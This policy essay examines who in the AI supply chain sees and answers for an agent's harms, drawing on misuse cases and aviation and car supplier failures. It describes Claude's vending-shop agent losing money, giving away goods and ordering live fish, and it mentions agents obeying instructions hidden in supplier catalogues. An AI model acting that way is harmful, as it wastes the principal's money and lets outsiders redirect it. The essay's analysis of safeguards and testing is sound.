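OpenAI could expect to win customers annoyed by Anthropic's rule. If its system works, it could also detect slow misuse without a large store of private data. But the system's signals can only cover kinds of misuse that somebody has already defined. Staff who receive a signal would presumably have no conversation to read, so they would find it hard to recognise a false alarm or a new kind of misuse.

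Anthropic has since announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to introduce in phases beginning in autumn 2026. The safeguards combine automated monitoring with the option of keeping the retained data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Businesses that can accept the standard retention rule can already use Fable 5.2.

### Intermediaries and tasks split among models

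A provider may not receive the requests. When a firm rents Claude through another company's cloud, that company holds the account and may process the requests itself. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but Anthropic may not know who the customer is or what it asks for. Safety checks can also differ. For example, Anthropic says it scans uploads for child abuse images on its own services. In June it extended the 30-day rule to third-party platforms, which suggests that it considered the gap too dangerous for its strongest models.

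An agent may also use several models. The small firm could save money by sending catalogue searches to a cheap model and contract comparisons to a stronger one from another company. Each provider would then see part of the agent's work, and perhaps only one would see the orders.

Malicious users can also hide their work from any one provider by splitting it among several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts. The prompts appeared to be meant for other companies' models, so OpenAI could see the prompts but not the resulting videos. By February 2026 OpenAI was warning that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If one stage runs on an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers, no provider sees that stage.

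### Risks that exist only in one setting

Even complete records would not reveal every danger. Reed and colleagues argue that no party in the supply chain has a complete picture, and agents make this harder to fix. The user sets an agent's goal, but the agent decides how to pursue it. It can recruit other AI systems, some of them untrustworthy, and its behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions. A description that was accurate when the hospital bought the agent might therefore be wrong a few months later.

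Reed and colleagues conclude that the user should remain primarily responsible, but that regulators should also hold suppliers accountable based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft paid for the research, and the idea that nobody has complete information is convenient for a large supplier, though the proposal to regulate suppliers is not.

Gardhouse and colleagues give an example of a risk that depends on where an agent is used. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its own office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. Months later Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight, including a second AI agent as chief executive, and the results in its offices improved substantially. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system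 lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Anthropic had made the model and run the shop, so it knew far more about this agent than a provider normally knows about a customer's. It had also tested the system in its own office, but the people around the vending machine were different at the Journal. More disclosure between companies would not have shown how the agent would respond to them, because nobody knew until the Journal's staff started asking for things.

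Disclosure helps with faults that one party knows about and another doesn't. The European Union has recently amended its AI Act to require more of it. If a firm adapts someone else's AI system for a high-risk use, the original provider must tell the firm about the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give it access for testing. The duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for such uses, so cautious providers can easily avoid it.

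Gardhouse and colleagues also note that makers of the tools an agent uses, such as a supplier catalogue or a payment service, mostly fall outside the Act's categories. Providers must report serious incidents only when they can establish a causal link to their system or model, which is difficult when the cause lies in how several companies' products interact. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information already collected under the Act, so that it could see connections that no single company can.

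### What a provider sees across many customers

A large model provider already has some of that wider view. Unlike the hospital, which sees only its own agent, the provider receives requests from many customers and can notice when separate accounts do the same suspicious thing.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that asked ChatGPT for short comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills. Many Americans hold that view, so a single request for such a comment would not look suspicious. But these users wrote in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in the voices of various Americans, and disguised their location with VPNs. They also asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that explained how they avoided detection on social media.

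OpenAI still needed information from outside its own service. It checked public posts on X to see where the comments had appeared and whether anyone had read them. Most had attracted little or no attention. It also found related X accounts spreading false claims about a ChatGPT data breach. None of them appeared to have posted text from its models, so OpenAI's logs would not have exposed them. For a second group of ChatGPT accounts, it could not establish which organisation the users worked for.

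Another investigation, into a Cambodian scam operation, began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Scammers meet their victims on WhatsApp, but OpenAI may see only a request to translate a polite message.

Suppliers' published enforcement totals are large but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 in the six months before that. OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts, and it disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. Neither company's figures separate agents from people typing into a chatbot.

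Anthropic's number also includes bans for reasons other than dangerous use. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) notes that the company bans people for being under 18 or for opening accounts in unsupported countries. Some of the nearly eightfold rise may reflect enforcement of such rules, or people opening new accounts after a ban, but Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000 of them, about one in ten. The successful appeals are a tiny share of all bans, but most banned users never appealed, so that share is a poor measure of how many bans were mistakes.

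Anthropic's child safety reports show more clearly what automated detection does well. In the same six months, the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. About 84 per cent came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with a database of known images, and 13 per cent came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. The difference may partly reflect how often people share old images, but software finds copies of known material much more reliably than it recognises new material.

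Seeing many accounts therefore helps a provider most with misuse that is repeated across them. It would help less with the glove order. The provider might notice if agents at 50 hospitals all began ordering in boxes, but if only one hospital had changed its units, nothing in the provider's data would show that a large order was a mistake.

### Who noticed: a rifle, a teddy bear and a military customer

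In three well-known cases a supplier cut off a customer after the problem had become public, or while it was becoming public.

The first, in January 2025, involved an engineer known online as sts_3d, who had connected a motorised rifle to OpenAI's voice service. In his video he said they were under attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle turned and fired at the walls. Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* adds that the engineer had been posting videos of the motorised mount since August and that the gun fired only blanks. After the video spread widely on Reddit, OpenAI closed his access.

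OpenAI told Futurism that it had "proactively identified" the violation and contacted the developer before the reporter asked. That may well be true, but the statement doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's monitoring found the rifle or an employee saw the video. The rifle would have been hard to detect through monitoring because it was visible only in the video. A player shouting at a video game could send the model the same words and get the same directions back.

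Outsiders clearly noticed the teddy bear's problems before OpenAI did. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG published tests of Kumma, an AI toy from the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear told researchers how to find and light matches, and discussed sex in detail in conversations that lasted up to an hour. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies.

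Here the dangerous material was in the model's answers, which OpenAI's service had produced. Much of it would have been unremarkable in a conversation with an adult, so a filter could not have identified it as dangerous without information that the model was speaking through a child's toy. FoloToy's instructions to the model may have made that obvious, but the company has not published them. OpenAI could also have found the problem as PIRG did, by buying a bear and talking to it. If OpenAI had not abandoned its application review in 2022, it would at least have known about the bear.

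The suspension was short. AFP reported that FoloToy's website listed Kumma as running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Before the end of the month, Futurism found that customers could choose OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models for the bear, and concluded that the suspension was over. FoloToy had restarted sales after briefly withdrawing its toys. The public can't tell what OpenAI checked before its models became available for the bear again.

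The third case is the best documented, though it concerns cloud storage and AI services rather than an agent. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products, with help from an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the military had broken Microsoft's terms. The review included interviews with dozens of employees and an examination of documents. On 6 August the Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Lawfare identifies the customer as Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit.

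Covington reviewed Microsoft's own financial records, documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. It found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had presumably been billing for that storage. A storage bill doesn't show what a customer is storing, but it can confirm an allegation that names a place and a purpose. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

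Some people inside Microsoft may have known more. PC Gamer's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military from some services after investigation* repeats the Guardian's allegation that the company's engineers had worked closely with Unit 8200 to build the system. If so, part of the problem was that their knowledge did not reach the people responsible for enforcing the terms. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* listed remedies for this problem, including an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse of its technology and stronger reviews before it signs national security contracts. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*, nobody examined the contents of the military's data, so the central allegation remains only partly confirmed.

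Microsoft's limited view also made its remedy hard to check. According to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, the company would not tell reporters how it would prevent the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft later noted press reports that the military apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, where Microsoft could not see it.

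### The cases nobody reported

These cases show that a supplier can serve a customer for some time without recognising a serious breach, even when some of the evidence is in its own records. They can't show how often that happens. The rifle, the bear and the surveillance archive became public because each made a good news story, and problems that journalists or campaigners find are more likely to reach the news than those a supplier finds itself. Most of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans got no publicity. A provider may have quietly closed the accounts of other people building rifles. If so, these three cases make suppliers look less observant than they are.

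News reports and ban figures leave out misuse that nobody has noticed. To estimate how much there is, a provider could, for example, have testers build agents that break its rules in realistic ways, run them on ordinary accounts and measure what share its monitoring finds. Neither Anthropic's ban figures nor OpenAI's case studies include such a detection rate, so a rising number of bans could mean that detection is improving, that misuse is growing, or both.

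The model provider is even less likely to hear about accidents than about misuse. If an agent used the wrong unit and ordered a hundred times too many gloves, the hospital would complain to the small software firm, which would correct the unit and apologise. The firm would have little reason to tell the model provider, and some reason not to. Another firm's agent could then make the same mistake at another hospital, and the provider's logs would show two large orders that went through without an error.

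## Hazards that vehicle and aircraft suppliers missed or did not report

No rule requires a small software firm to tell the model provider when it corrects a unit error in its agent, so a firm that stays silent isn't hiding anything. Suppliers to carmakers and aircraft makers have also missed hazards or not reported them, sometimes with fatal results.

Some suppliers have hidden faults in their parts to avoid paying for them, but others have failed to stop a danger for different reasons. The company that wrote the flight-control software for the Boeing 737 MAX seems not to have understood that the software was dangerous. An engineer at a subcontractor on the DC-10 airliner understood the danger exactly, but his managers kept his warning inside the company. The maker of an ignition switch for General Motors (GM) told GM that the switch was too weak, and GM accepted it anyway. A rule that would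 have helped in one of these cases might have done nothing in the others, even though all three suppliers appeared to outsiders to have kept quiet.

### The 737 MAX and the company that wrote its software

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

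Boeing designed MCAS. Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, built the computer that MCAS ran on and wrote the code to Boeing's specifications. The Washington Post's *Boeing's 737 MAX parts 'from all over the world,' including Rockwell Collins* (2019) adds that Boeing typically dealt with regulators itself after a supplier delivered its product.

According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, the choices that made MCAS dangerous were Boeing's. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Boeing first limited each MCAS movement of the tail to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. Since the tail could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, two uncorrected movements were enough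 to push it all the way. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, one level below "hazardous". Regulators accept a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one up to once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the crash. Each aircraft had two sensors, so one failure in that time was a rate of one per million sensor-hours. That rate was acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one.

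A single failure is weak evidence for a rate. Boeing's longer record for the 737 fleet shows 25 false stall warnings in 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours, which is right at the limit. But because of the rating, Boeing also didn't do a detailed failure analysis of MCAS, which the rules required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. That analysis would have shown that MCAS depended on a single sensor.

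The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice an unwanted movement of the tail, react within about three seconds and correct it fully. Boeing tested this in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. On the Lion Air aircraft, the stall warning shook the control column continuously, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, who had the same fault and survived, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution.

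A programmer at Collins could probably see that MCAS took its data from one sensor. How dangerous that was depended on Boeing's rating, its simulator tests and what it had told pilots. The New York Times' *Far From the Spotlight, a Boeing Partner Feels the Heat* (2019) gives some reasons to think Collins should have questioned the design anyway. A former Collins engineer called relying on one sensor "a no-go". Collins had also documented a safety analysis of the flight-control software in December 2016, three months before the FAA certified the aircraft. It had dealt with a similar danger on an earlier 737, where one faulty altitude sensor could make an automatic system cut the engines' power. Collins had updated its own software to compare two sensors by 2006.

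However, the engineer had not worked on the MAX and was speaking after two crashes. Collins said in legal filings that it had only carried out Boeing's design, and The Washington Post could not establish whether anyone at Collins had raised concerns. On this evidence, Collins knew how MCAS worked but may well not have known how dangerous it was. It also had little commercial reason to challenge Boeing, because Boeing and Airbus together accounted for about a third of its sales.

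### The warning that did not work

The record of what Boeing and Collins told each other is fuller for another piece of software, the AOA Disagree alert. It was supposed to warn pilots when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX. Boeing also sold an optional dial that showed the angle itself, and fewer than 20 per cent of the aircraft had one.

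The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the alert came to depend on the dial:

- In June 2014 Collins noticed that Boeing's requirement did not make clear whether the alert should work without the dial, and asked.
- In November Boeing answered that it should, and Collins wrote the software accordingly.
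- In May 2015 Boeing reported a separate fault, in which the alert could appear when a sensor was sending no valid data.
- In July Collins corrected that fault by making the software check first that the dial was on display. This silenced the alert on every aircraft without a dial. Boeing tested the correction, saw that the fault had gone, and accepted it.

Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It sent a problem report to Collins but told nobody else outside the company. At a weekly meeting with Collins that November, it confirmed that the repair would wait until 2020. Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and in August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. The FAA and the airlines learned of the mistake only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing then publicly blamed its software supplier.

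For more than a year, Collins knew that most MAX aircraft lacked a working alert, but Boeing's customers did not know. Boeing was responsible for telling them, and Collins may have assumed that it had. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, but KNKT listed its absence among the factors that contributed to the crash, because the alert could have helped the pilots understand the failure and mechanics find the bad sensor.

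Collins and Boeing held joint reviews and exchanged written questions, answers and problem reports, so the failure did not come from a lack of communication. But these exchanges covered whether the software matched the requirement, and they did not include the people who needed to know that the alert was not working.

### The DC-10 cargo door

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, built the fuselage and cargo doors of the DC-10 for McDonnell Douglas. The latches on the rear cargo door had to travel past a certain point to hold. If the electric motor stopped before they reached it, a baggage handler could still force the outside handle shut, and the cockpit light would indicate that the door was locked.

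On 12 June 1972 the rear door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off near Windsor, Ontario (NTSB, *Aircraft Accident Report*, 1973). As air rushed out of the hold, the higher pressure in the cabin pushed part of the floor down and damaged the control cables beneath it. The pilots managed to land, and nobody died.

Two weeks later Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, wrote to his superior, J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's DC-10 work. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, Applegate thought that a series of changes had steadily made the door less safe, and that McDonnell Douglas was preparing to let Convair take the blame. *Turkish Airlines 981*, an article on the blog of the flight company MiGFlug, quotes his prediction that cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years, and that he "would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane."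 He wanted Convair's top managers to press McDonnell Douglas to change the cabin floor so that losing a door would no longer bring down the aircraft.

Hurt did not dispute the facts. Lawsuits after the later crash revealed that he had financial and contractual reasons for not pressing the matter. Convair's contract in effect required it to object to any design it thought unsafe, and it had accepted the original design without objection. Hurt expected McDonnell Douglas to treat a warning in 1972 as an admission that Convair should have spoken years earlier, and then to charge Convair for the redesign. The two companies were already negotiating over who would pay for changes to the door. McDonnell Douglas had also told Convair's engineers to wait for instructions when they brought up the floor earlier. Convair's senior managers then discussed the memo, concluded that McDonnell Douglas already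 knew what was in it, and did not forward it.

The contract term was meant to make the supplier report dangers. It did so only at the beginning, because an engineer who recognised a danger late could not report it without exposing his company to the cost of having missed it.

Convair could not easily go to the regulator, because its contract left contact with the FAA to McDonnell Douglas. In 1969 Convair had given McDonnell Douglas a draft analysis of how the door could fail, including some failures that ended with the door opening in flight and the loss of the aircraft. The analysis that McDonnell Douglas later submitted to the FAA did not include those failures.

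Convair's managers had a point when they said their customer already knew. McDonnell Douglas had seen a door blow off during a test in 1970, and Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* notes that FAA inspectors knew about that test too. The memo would not have told either of them about a new fault, but it would have given them a written forecast of fatal crashes from the company that built the fuselage, which is much harder to dismiss than a test result.

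The FAA could act without help from Convair. Normally it would have issued an airworthiness directive, which is public. The encyclopedia entry *DC-10 Case* explains that the FAA also had a duty to promote the aviation industry, and that a directive would have helped Lockheed, which sold a competing aircraft. Instead, the head of the FAA made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas, under which the company sent service bulletins to the DC-10's owners without publicity.

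On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door about ten minutes after leaving Paris, at roughly 11,000 feet according to the FAA. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that workers had modified the door before delivery, but the workers had not done all of the modifications.

The FAA made the changes compulsory only then. Its amended directive, *AD 74-08-04* (1975), required airlines to fit inspection ports to the cargo doors before further flight if they had not already done so. McDonnell Douglas had described that change in a bulletin dated 19 June 1972, one week after the Windsor accident.

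### General Motors' ignition switch

In the late 1990s GM designed an ignition switch for several car models. The specification called for a torque of 20 newton-centimetres to turn the key from "run" to "accessory", according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. A one-kilogram weight two centimetres from the centre of the key exerts roughly that much torque. GM chose Eaton to make the switch, and Delphi took over that business in 2001.

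Delphi's tests showed that the switch turned too easily. Early in 2002 it told Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible, and warned him that a stronger spring might harm the switch's electrical performance. He told Delphi not to change the switch. Anton Valukas, the lawyer whom GM later hired to investigate, found "no question" that DeGiorgio knew the switch fell short of requirements when he approved it that year, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014).

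The switch was so weak that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could turn off the engine of a moving car. This also cut power to the airbags, so they did not inflate in a crash. In 2004 a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on GM's own test track when the driver's knee brushed the key. For years most of the GM staff who dealt with the complaints treated stalling as an inconvenience, partly because they did not realise that it disabled the airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that by June 2014 GM had acknowledged more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

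Delphi could have spoken up again on at least two occasions. The first was when GM's engineers looked at the stalling complaints and considered several remedies, including some that Delphi had suggested. GM documents described in The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) show that cost played a major role in the decision not to recall the cars at that stage. The second was in April 2006, when DeGiorgio approved a stronger spring and plunger for future cars, according to Fortune (2014). He did not change the part number, and Delphi knew that it was making a different switch under the old number. GM's investigators later struggled to understand why older cars had the problem and newer ones did not, because the part number was the same.

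Delphi's chief executive, Rodney O'Neal, defended the company in 2014 by telling senators that GM had knowingly approved a switch with less torque than the original target, and that this approval set the final specification. By that reasoning, the switch stopped being defective when DeGiorgio signed the form. The defence has some merit, because a supplier can't know what every tolerance means for a finished car, and GM had connected the switch to the airbags. But it also lets two companies settle a safety margin between themselves when the people in the car bear the risk.

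Delphi had told only DeGiorgio. Valukas testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that he alone had approved a switch far below GM's specification. DeGiorgio alerted nobody else, so Delphi's disclosure never reached the people at GM who could have understood what it meant. Something similar can easily happen with an AI model. A provider may publish a list of known weaknesses, and a programmer at the small software firm may read it, decide that they are tolerable and not tell the hospital.

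### Written assumptions of use

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A company that designs a chip for many carmakers can't know how each car will use it, so the standard lets the company develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", based on stated assumptions about the vehicle.

These assumptions of use cover what the part will do, how serious its failure would be, and how the rest of the vehicle will catch a failure. A chip maker might assume that a separate timer will shut the system down if the chip stops sending it a regular signal. The carmaker must check each assumption against its own design before relying on the chip. If the car has no such timer, the carmaker has to add one, ask for a different chip, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

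An assumption of use, unlike a usage policy, states what must be true of the customer's product for the part to be safe, and ideally why. Anthropic's policy comes close to this with its rule that equipment must stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection.

An assumption can be false without anybody noticing, so it is more useful when it comes with a test that fails if the assumption is wrong. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had a constant error of 21 degrees, probably because Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had calibrated it with equipment other than the type named in the repair manual. That equipment had a switch for relative or absolute readings, and the staff had no written instructions on which position to use. With the switch in the wrong position, calibration could appear to succeed while introducing an error into the sensor. After the crash, Collins revised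 the manual and added a test that checks the measuring equipment.

Assumptions about people need testing too. Boeing's written assumption about how quickly and fully pilots would respond followed FAA guidance, but Boeing never tested it on pilots who faced all the alarms at once. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider how every possible alert would affect pilots' responses. The assumption that a person will review each order also needs testing, because someone who approves 60 sensible orders a day may well approve an absurd one.

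### An assumption of use for the purchasing agent

Suppose the model provider knows that its model sometimes accepts implausible quantities. "Use with appropriate oversight" would not help the small firm, because nobody can tell whether the firm has complied. A usable version for the hospital might read:

The model can propose an order that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, and may miss a change of unit. Before an order becomes binding, a check that does not use the model must compare the order's total price with the hospital's usual spending on that item. If the price is more than three times that amount, the check must hold the order until a buyer has confirmed the quantity and unit with the ward.

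The check compares prices because comparing quantities would miss a change in units. Suppose the hospital normally orders 2,000 pairs of gloves, which is 20 boxes of 100 pairs. After the stock system starts counting in boxes, the agent still orders 2,000 and gets 2,000 boxes. A quantity check would pass this order because the number has not changed. At $12 a box, however, the order costs $24,000 instead of the usual $240. The price check would hold it, because the manufacturer's price does not depend on how the hospital counts its stock.

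A check that uses the same data source as the agent can repeat the agent's mistake, and MCAS originally had no second source. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The FAA (2020) required new flight-control software before the MAX could fly again.

The provider, the small firm and the hospital each have to write part of the assumption. The provider can describe the weakness and require an independent check, because both apply to every firm that lets the model place orders. The small firm knows that the manufacturer's quoted price is available at the right moment. Only the hospital can set the threshold of three, because it knows whether a new ward or a flu season could triple an ordinary order. The small firm can then test the check by sending an order for 2,000 boxes from a test account, and the hospital can repeat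 the test whenever it changes its stock system.

Other weaknesses would need assumptions of their own:

| Possible weakness | Assumption about the product | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model may obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's catalogue | The agent's login can buy only from suppliers the hospital has approved | Plant a false instruction in a test listing |
| The model may repeat an order if a confirmation is slow | The ordering system holds a second identical order on the same day | Delay a confirmation and count the orders |
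| A new version of the model may behave differently | The firm repeats its tests before it changes version | Compare both versions on last month's orders |
| The provider may suspend the service | Hospital staff can order infusion sets without the agent | Switch off the agent for a day |

There are good objections to copying the car industry here. A chip has a fixed design, and its maker can often calculate how frequently it will fail. A model provider can say that its model sometimes accepts wrong quantities, but not how often it will do so with a particular hospital's data. The list of weaknesses also includes only those already found, and nobody foresaw what the Wall Street Journal's staff would get out of Claude's vending machine.

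The list may also be too long for small customers to use. A general-purpose model has weaknesses that matter in medicine, law, accounting and many other fields, and a firm of ten people won't work through them all, whereas carmakers employ safety engineers to do this. A provider worried about blame could also make the list long on purpose, so that the customer would have broken some assumption whatever went wrong. A short list for each common kind of agent, such as agents that spend money, would be more honest, and customers would be more likely to read it.

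### Interface agreements

An assumption of use can go out of date as soon as one party changes something, so ISO 26262 also requires a development interface agreement when a carmaker and a supplier share the work on a safety-related system. The agreement sets out who does each safety task, what documents the companies will exchange, and who is responsible on each side. Each company names a safety manager, and the supplier must tell the carmaker about safety problems as they come up.

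Such an agreement might have helped most in the GM case. Delphi dealt with the engineer who had designed the switch and was tired of it. A named safety manager would have given Delphi someone else to tell, who had less reason to want the problem to disappear. ISO 26262 did not exist in 2002, however, and it might not cover a weak spring in a switch because it deals with electronic malfunctions. An agreement requiring Boeing to share its hazard rating would have shown Collins's engineers that Boeing considered a single sensor good enough, and why.

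For the purchasing agent, an interface agreement could be a page long. The hospital would tell the firm before changing units, suppliers or the ordering system. The firm would tell the provider about any order that was wrong by more than a factor of ten, even if it had corrected the order. The provider would tell the firm about similar mistakes in other customers' agents, and give notice before changing or retiring the model. Each would name a person to receive these messages. The firm's report matters most, because without it the provider would see only an order that went through without an error.

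Small firms can't negotiate their own terms, so the provider would have to offer the agreement to everyone and employ people to read the warnings it received. The agreement should also protect firms that give a warning late. If reporting a fault counted as admitting that the firm should have found it sooner, the firm would be in Convair's position.

### Duties to report to the regulator

An interface agreement connects a supplier only with its customer, so it does not help when the customer ignores the problem. American law therefore requires some companies to report defects directly to the regulator.

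The main federal rule for aircraft, 14 CFR 21.3, applies to companies that hold an FAA approval for an aircraft design, for replacement parts or for certain standard equipment. A company must report to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a failure or defect in something it made has caused an event on the rule's list, such as a brake failure or a flight-control malfunction that interferes with normal control. It must also report a defect in a part that has already left its quality system if the defect could cause one of those events.

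Federal motor vehicle safety regulations (49 CFR Part 573) require a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of determining that it exists and is related to safety. If a supplier's defective part went into only one carmaker's vehicles, a report from either company counts for both. If it went into several carmakers' vehicles, the supplier must report the part, and each carmaker must report its vehicles.

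These duties would have had little effect on the three cases. Collins could not report a danger it had not recognised, and Boeing had classed the inoperative alert as no danger. Convair was building to McDonnell Douglas's approved design, and section 21.3 puts the duty to report on the holder of the approval. Delphi's switch was used only in GM's cars, so it was natural to leave the decision to GM. GM took more than a decade to determine that the switch was defective. Both rules depend on a company's own determination, so a company that never makes one has no duty to report.

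Protecting employees who report hazards addresses part of this problem. In 2012, Congress protected employees of car parts suppliers from retaliation for reporting safety defects. It extended similar protection to employees of aircraft makers' suppliers in December 2020, after the MAX crashes. An engineer in Applegate's position today could go to the FAA himself, whatever his employer had agreed with its customer. That would still take courage, but his managers could no longer lawfully punish him for it.

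If lawmakers wanted a similar duty for AI, the car rule on shared parts would be a sensible place to start. Because a foundation model goes into the products of thousands of firms, such a rule would require its provider to report a defect in the model rather than leave that to each integrator. However, "defect" would be hard to define. A tendency to accept unusual quantities is harmless in a program that drafts emails but could be serious in one that orders drugs, and a provider could reasonably call it a known limitation.

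The aircraft rule avoids some of that argument by listing the events that must be reported. A regulator could similarly require a report whenever an agent spends more than ten times what its user intended, or continues after someone tells it to stop. The small firm could recognize such an event without deciding whose fault it was. The regulator could then tell whether the firm's report about the gloves was the first of its kind or the twentieth.

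## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Reporting a bad glove order to a regulator might prevent another, but it doesn't settle who pays for the loss. Among companies, that depends mostly on their contracts. Suppliers write the standard contracts, which leave most of the cost of an agent's mistakes with the organisation that uses it. Contracts matter much less when an agent injures someone who never signed one.

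### What model and cloud companies promise

If the small software firm builds its purchasing agent on Claude, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply. Anthropic supplies the model "as is", without promising that its answers are accurate or that it is fit for any particular purpose. The firm has to judge whether an output suits its use and whether a person should review it first.

If Anthropic breaks one of the few promises it makes, a liability cap limits the firm's recovery to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic also excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and revenue, even when it could have foreseen them. These limits apply to negligence as well as breach of contract.

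Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), has a similar customer agreement, but its liability cap counts only payments for the service that caused the loss. A firm that spends $50,000 a year with AWS, including $1,200 on the server that failed, could recover at most $1,200.

OpenAI has been slightly more generous. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it promised that its services would work materially as documented, and it lifted the 12-month liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The version that replaced it in January 2026 keeps the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms.

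Customers who use beta services get less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for a beta service to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower.

AWS's responsible AI policy (2025) makes customers and their end users responsible for all "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on its AI services. AWS also sells AgentCore Payments, which passes messages between an agent, a digital wallet and a seller so that the agent can pay for things. The service terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the resulting transactions and disputes, even though AWS reserves the right to limit the size and frequency of payments. AWS removed the service's preview label in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline*.

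Suspending a customer costs a provider little under these terms. Anthropic can suspend a firm that it reasonably believes is breaking the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. If a suspension left the hospital unable to order infusion sets, the firm could not recover its losses from Anthropic under the contract, even if the firm had not broken the policy.

### Who covers claims by outsiders

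An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. Model providers give their customers one for claims that the AI's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. It doesn't cover losses caused by an agent that buys the wrong thing or injures someone.

Even the copyright indemnity may not help much with agents. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service or outputs with technology from elsewhere, and OpenAI has a similar exclusion. Agents nearly always involve such combinations because they connect a model to other companies' databases and payment systems. AWS offers an indemnity for the output of its own models and some other products, but not for Claude. A firm that uses Claude through AWS has to rely on Anthropic, which disclaims responsibility for the cloud marketplace.

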